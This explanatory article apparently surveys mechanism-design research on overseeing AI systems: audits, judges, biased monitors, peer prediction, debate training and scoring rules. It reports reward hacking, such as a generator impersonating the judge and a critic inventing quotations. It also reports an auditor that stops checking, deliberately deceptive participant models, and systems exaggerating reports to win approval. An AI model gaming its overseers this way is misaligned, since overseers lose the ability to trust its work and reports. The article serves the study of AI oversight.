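Tripling the penalty reduces auditing by two-thirds and leaves misconduct unchanged. Doubling the reward for a catch halves misconduct. The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out this "paradox of penalties" decades earlier, and Agarwal and colleagues do not present the formulas as new. They note that harsher punishments reduce inspection in laboratory experiments, but that offenders respond to them more than the theory predicts.

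The paradox arises because the auditor can stop checking. An overseer who commits to auditing 10% of answers avoids it, since any penalty above 30 points is then enough to deter seeking a gain of 3. The overseer must keep auditing even when almost every answer is good.

Audits deter bad answers only if the judge condemns bad answers more often than good ones, whatever the audit rate or penalty. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of bad answers but also 30% of good ones. A bad answer then raises the chance of a penalty by only 50 percentage points per audit, compared with 100 for a judge who makes no errors, so the audit rate needed to deter misconduct doubles from 30% to 60%.

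### What the solver and auditor learned

The equilibrium is not stable, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training. In their experiment, the solver and the auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or declined. In each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favoring those that had recently given good results on held-out problems.

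Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all the solver's responses, but stayed at about 60% under two fixed reward schemes and when the solver trained alone. On 400 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, 57% of responses were wrong programs, compared with 84% under one of the fixed schemes.

The solver achieved much of this by declining to answer, and it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the model trained with that fixed scheme. But when Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, it failed 99% of them, compared with 85% of the whole set. They trained each system only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

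Auditing collapsed under one of the fixed schemes. As the solver got better at programming, the auditor gained less and less from checking its work. Midway through training, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of the time, so the remaining errors went unnoticed.

The new information in this experiment came from the problems' test suites, which determined whether each program was correct. The study therefore shows how to use a measurement of V when the overseer already has one for every output.

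### Sending suspicious outputs to a judge

For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge, such as a human expert, review all the answers that the auditor flags and only a random share of the others. The random choice comes after the answer and the auditor's decision to flag it or not are final, and neither model sees it. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both models can lose reward, so the auditor gains nothing by leaving an error unflagged.

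The overseer has to weight the results, because flagged answers are not typical. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and the judge finds 60 of them wrong. The judge then reviews a random 45 of the other 900, or 5%, and finds 3 wrong. Each of these 3 stands for 20 unflagged answers, so the estimate is 60 + 60 = 120 wrong answers, or 12%. Without the weights, the overseer would divide 63 errors by 145 reviews and get 43%. The estimate is noisy because the random sample is small. If the judge had found one error in it instead of three, the estimate would have been 80 wrong answers.

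A gap penalty can use the same weights. The overseer would penalize a flagged report by its measured gap, and an unflagged report by 20 times its measured gap if the judge happened to review it. The detector for tidy data would flag report C, which would always get a penalty of 7. It would miss report D, which would get a penalty of 140 one time in 20, or 7 on average. Using the detector to choose audits is safer than using its estimate as the penalty, because the detector's errors make the penalties noisier but their average still equals the gap that the judge would find.

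The estimates are right only by the judge's standard, as Agarwal and colleagues stress, so they miss any error the judge cannot see. One way to test the judge is to plant errors. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. An overseer could slip in reports whose data it had invented, since it would already know what they were worth. This tests the judge only on flaws the overseer can think of.

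### A monitor that knows the bias

Audits measure true value directly. A monitor might instead know how a system's aims differ from the overseer's, without knowing the right answer to any particular task. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out what such a monitor could do.

In their example, an AI system, the actor, chooses a number a. The best choice, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the actor observes it. The overseer's loss is (a − θ)². The actor has a bias b and prefers θ + b. For instance, a could be a project's budget, θ the right budget and b the amount by which the actor prefers to overspend. The monitor observes b but not θ.

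Suppose the monitor adds a reward of −2ba, which is a constant charge of 2b per unit of a. The actor then maximizes

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(a − θ − b) − 2b = 0, so a = θ. With a bias of 0.3, a charge of 0.6 per unit makes the actor choose the right budget for every project, although the monitor never learns what that budget is.

This charge is a gap penalty. If the actor's own payoff is the proxy U and the overseer's is V = −(a − θ)², the gap is

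U − V = 2ba − (2bθ + b²)

The actor's choice affects only the first term, so subtracting 2ba leads to the same choice as subtracting the whole gap. The monitor needs to know how the gap changes with the action, but it doesn't need to know V or the size of the gap. As with the pollution tax, the actor and the monitor have different information, and the charge combines it.

The method works because the bias is the same for every task. A system that overvalued each additional page of a report by a fixed amount would fit the model. The gap on report C depends on whether its data are genuine, so a monitor would need that information about each report.

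### When the monitor has its own bias

The monitor may also prefer θ + w to θ. It will then choose a reward of −2(b − w)a, which leads the actor to choose θ + w and gives the overseer a loss of w². Bergemann and colleagues compare this with two ways of giving the monitor less power. For illustration, the actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1.

If the monitor can only approve or reject, approval lets the actor do as it likes, and rejection imposes an action of 1/2. The overseer would prefer rejection, because its loss is 0.3² = 0.09 under approval and 1/12, or about 0.083, under rejection. The monitor approves, because its own loss is only 0.04 under approval and about 0.093 under rejection.

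If the monitor can limit the actor's choices, it sets a cap of 0.9. The actor then chooses θ + 0.3 until θ reaches 0.6, and 0.9 after that. The overseer's expected loss is

0.6 × 0.3² + ∫ (0.9 − θ)² dθ from 0.6 to 1 = 0.054 + 0.009 = 0.063

If the monitor can set rewards, the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The table adds the losses for an actor with no bias.

| Monitor's power | Overseer's loss, actor bias 0.3 | Overseer's loss, actor bias 0 |
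|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit the actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with more power corrects a biased actor more fully, but it also imposes its own bias on an actor that needed no correction. If the overseer has to decide how much power to give the monitor before anyone knows the actor's bias, approval is best when the chance of a biased actor is below about 9%, limits are best from 9% to 12%, and rewards are best above 12%.

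### A menu that makes the monitor report truthfully

Bergemann and colleagues also show how an overseer who knows only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias can avoid that bias completely. The monitor reports a figure b̂ for the actor's bias, and a menu fixed in advance converts this figure into a reward.

For actions between 0 and 1, the reward is −2b̂a. If the menu contained nothing else, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.2 instead of 0.3. The actor would then aim for θ + 0.1, which is exactly what the monitor wants. To prevent this, the menu also permits two extreme actions, ā, which is well above 1, and 1 − ā, which is well below 0. It forbids all other actions outside the range from 0 to 1.

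The rewards for the extreme actions depend on θ + b − b̂, which is where the actor's remaining bias leads it. The actor takes ā when this value is above 1, and 1 − ā when it is below 0. After a truthful report, the value equals θ, which always lies between 0 and 1, so the actor chooses θ. After a false report, the actor sometimes takes an extreme action that the monitor also dislikes.

Suppose ā is 9/5. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the actor jumps to 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.056, so it does better by reporting the bias truthfully. If the monitor's bias can be at most w̄, the proof requires ā to exceed 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄), which is about 1.56 when w̄ is 0.1.

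All of this assumes that the monitor observes the actor's bias exactly. The menu gives the monitor a reason to report the bias but does not provide a way to learn it. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a monitor might infer the bias from the actor's chain of thought. However, Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed that training can make this evidence less reliable.

The menu also makes honest mistakes much more expensive. Bergemann and colleagues do not calculate this cost, so the figures that follow are a separate calculation from their formulas. Suppose an unbiased monitor sincerely believes that the actor's bias is 0.2 when it is 0.3. Under the plain linear reward, the actor always chooses θ + 0.1, and the overseer loses 0.1² = 0.01. Under the menu with ā at 9/5, the expected loss is

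0.9 × 0.1² + ∫ (1.8 − θ)² dθ from 0.9 to 1 = 0.009 + 0.072 = 0.081

If the monitor misstates the actor's bias by 0.1 in either direction, the overseer loses about 0.08 under the menu, roughly eight times the 0.01 it loses under the linear reward. That is close to the 0.083 it would lose by imposing an action of 1/2 every time, without using the actor's knowledge. For a small mistake δ, the loss is δ² under the linear reward but roughly 0.64δ under the menu, so the difference is proportionally larger for smaller mistakes. Under the menu, a mistake of only 0.015 causes a loss of about 0.01, which is as much as the menu gains by removing a monitor bias of 0.1. The menu is therefore useful only with a monitor that measures the actor's bias very accurately.

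Another of Bergemann and colleagues' examples replaces the monitor with a second actor. The overseer's new information is how the two actors' biases are related, not how large they are. If the biases are equal and opposite, rewards that depend on the difference between the two actions can reveal and cancel both. With biases of 0.3 and −0.3, one version of these rewards leads the actors to θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. If both biases were really 0.3, the actors would agree, as judges on a panel do when they share an error, so the rewards would correct nothing and both actors would choose θ + 0.3.

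### Answers that predict other answers

An overseer with no informed monitor could compare answers from several systems. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a method called *peer prediction*. A small "expert" model estimates how likely another participant's answer is, first without seeing the answer under evaluation and then after seeing it. The score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability:

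score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If seeing the answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the score is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the score is about −0.69. The idea is that an answer from a participant who understands the question can often help predict other people's answers, including their mistakes, while a misleading answer helps less.

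Qiu and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to answer honestly, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. The proof requires all participants and experts to have the same beliefs about how the answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this requirement for large, varied groups.

In Qiu and colleagues' training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer score. The second stage restored most of the accuracy that the first had removed. It worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

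The new information comes from correlations between the participants' answers, and in this experiment three of the four participants were trying to answer honestly. If several systems had each extracted the figures from report C's source, invented figures would stand out because they would not help predict the other systems' answers. But if all the systems had learned the same false figures, their answers would predict one another very well. Under the theorem, participants are rewarded for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true. The theorem also does not establish what happens if participants collude.

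Bergemann and colleagues describe a version of peer scoring that can control what systems do as well as what they report. They assume that rewards can be as large as necessary, that different types of system have different beliefs, and that the overseer knows what each type believes about the others, which is a lot to know about systems whose aims are in doubt.

### A critic that argues against the answer

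In debate training, a second player helps the judge find errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Google Gemini model to play both sides. The model solved a mathematics problem as the generator, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

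Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at recognizing correct answers, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
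|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because an overseer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the generator reply restored accuracy almost to the level of a debate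 with the normal judge.

Debate provides new information when the critic finds errors that the judge would miss. In mathematics, the problem and the solution already contain everything needed to find an error, so a critic can point out what the judge overlooked in a form the judge can check. But to expose report C's invented data, a critic would need access to the source, and the judge would need some way to confirm what the critic found there.

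Even a critic that can identify correct solutions may have difficulty convincing a judge. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic to assess solutions, and it became accurate. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Mathematics has clear right answers, and they warn that persuasive arguments may be harder to distinguish from sound ones in other subjects.

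### Paying a system for its own estimate

The system that wrote report C may be the best source of information about it. An overseer could ask it for the probability that the data are genuine and score the answer with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest expected reward to a truthful report. Under one such rule, the Brier score, a system that assigns probability p but reports r has an expected loss (r − p)² greater than if it had reported p.

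A system may not report honestly if its report also determines whether the overseer accepts its work. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a system that is paid for accuracy and also benefits from approval. They prove that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the overseer's best approval rule gives some systems a reason to exaggerate.

However, the exaggeration is predictable. Suppose the overseer wants to approve work with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the system on the same scale as the Brier score. The system will exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get approval, because exaggerating by 0.3 loses it 0.3² = 0.09 in expected score. The overseer can therefore set the bar at 0.7. A system that estimates the chance at 50% reports 70% and gets approval, losing only 0.04. One that estimates it at 30% would lose 0.16 by reporting 70%,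 so it reports 30% and is rejected. The overseer makes every decision correctly, even though some reports are false.

To set the bar, the overseer has to know how much the system values approval. If approval is really worth 0.16, systems will exaggerate by up to 0.4, and a bar of 0.7 will admit work with a 30% chance of success. Report C is better than B only if the chance that its data are genuine is above 5/7. Since the bar must also be at most 1, a suitable bar exists only if approval is worth no more than (2/7)², or about 0.08.

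The new information comes from the system's private knowledge, but the overseer can reward accuracy only if it eventually observes the outcome, as Lovén and Tarkoma assume it does. If nobody ever learns whether C's data are genuine, the overseer cannot score the report, and the system can claim certainty without penalty.

Random audits could supply the outcomes. If the overseer audits a tenth of the reports and multiplies each accuracy payment by ten, the expected payment is the same as if it had audited them all. Without the multiplication, the expected loss from lying falls to a tenth. In the example with a 40% threshold, any system that believed its chance of success was above about 5% would then gain by claiming certainty to win approval, and no threshold could separate good work from bad.
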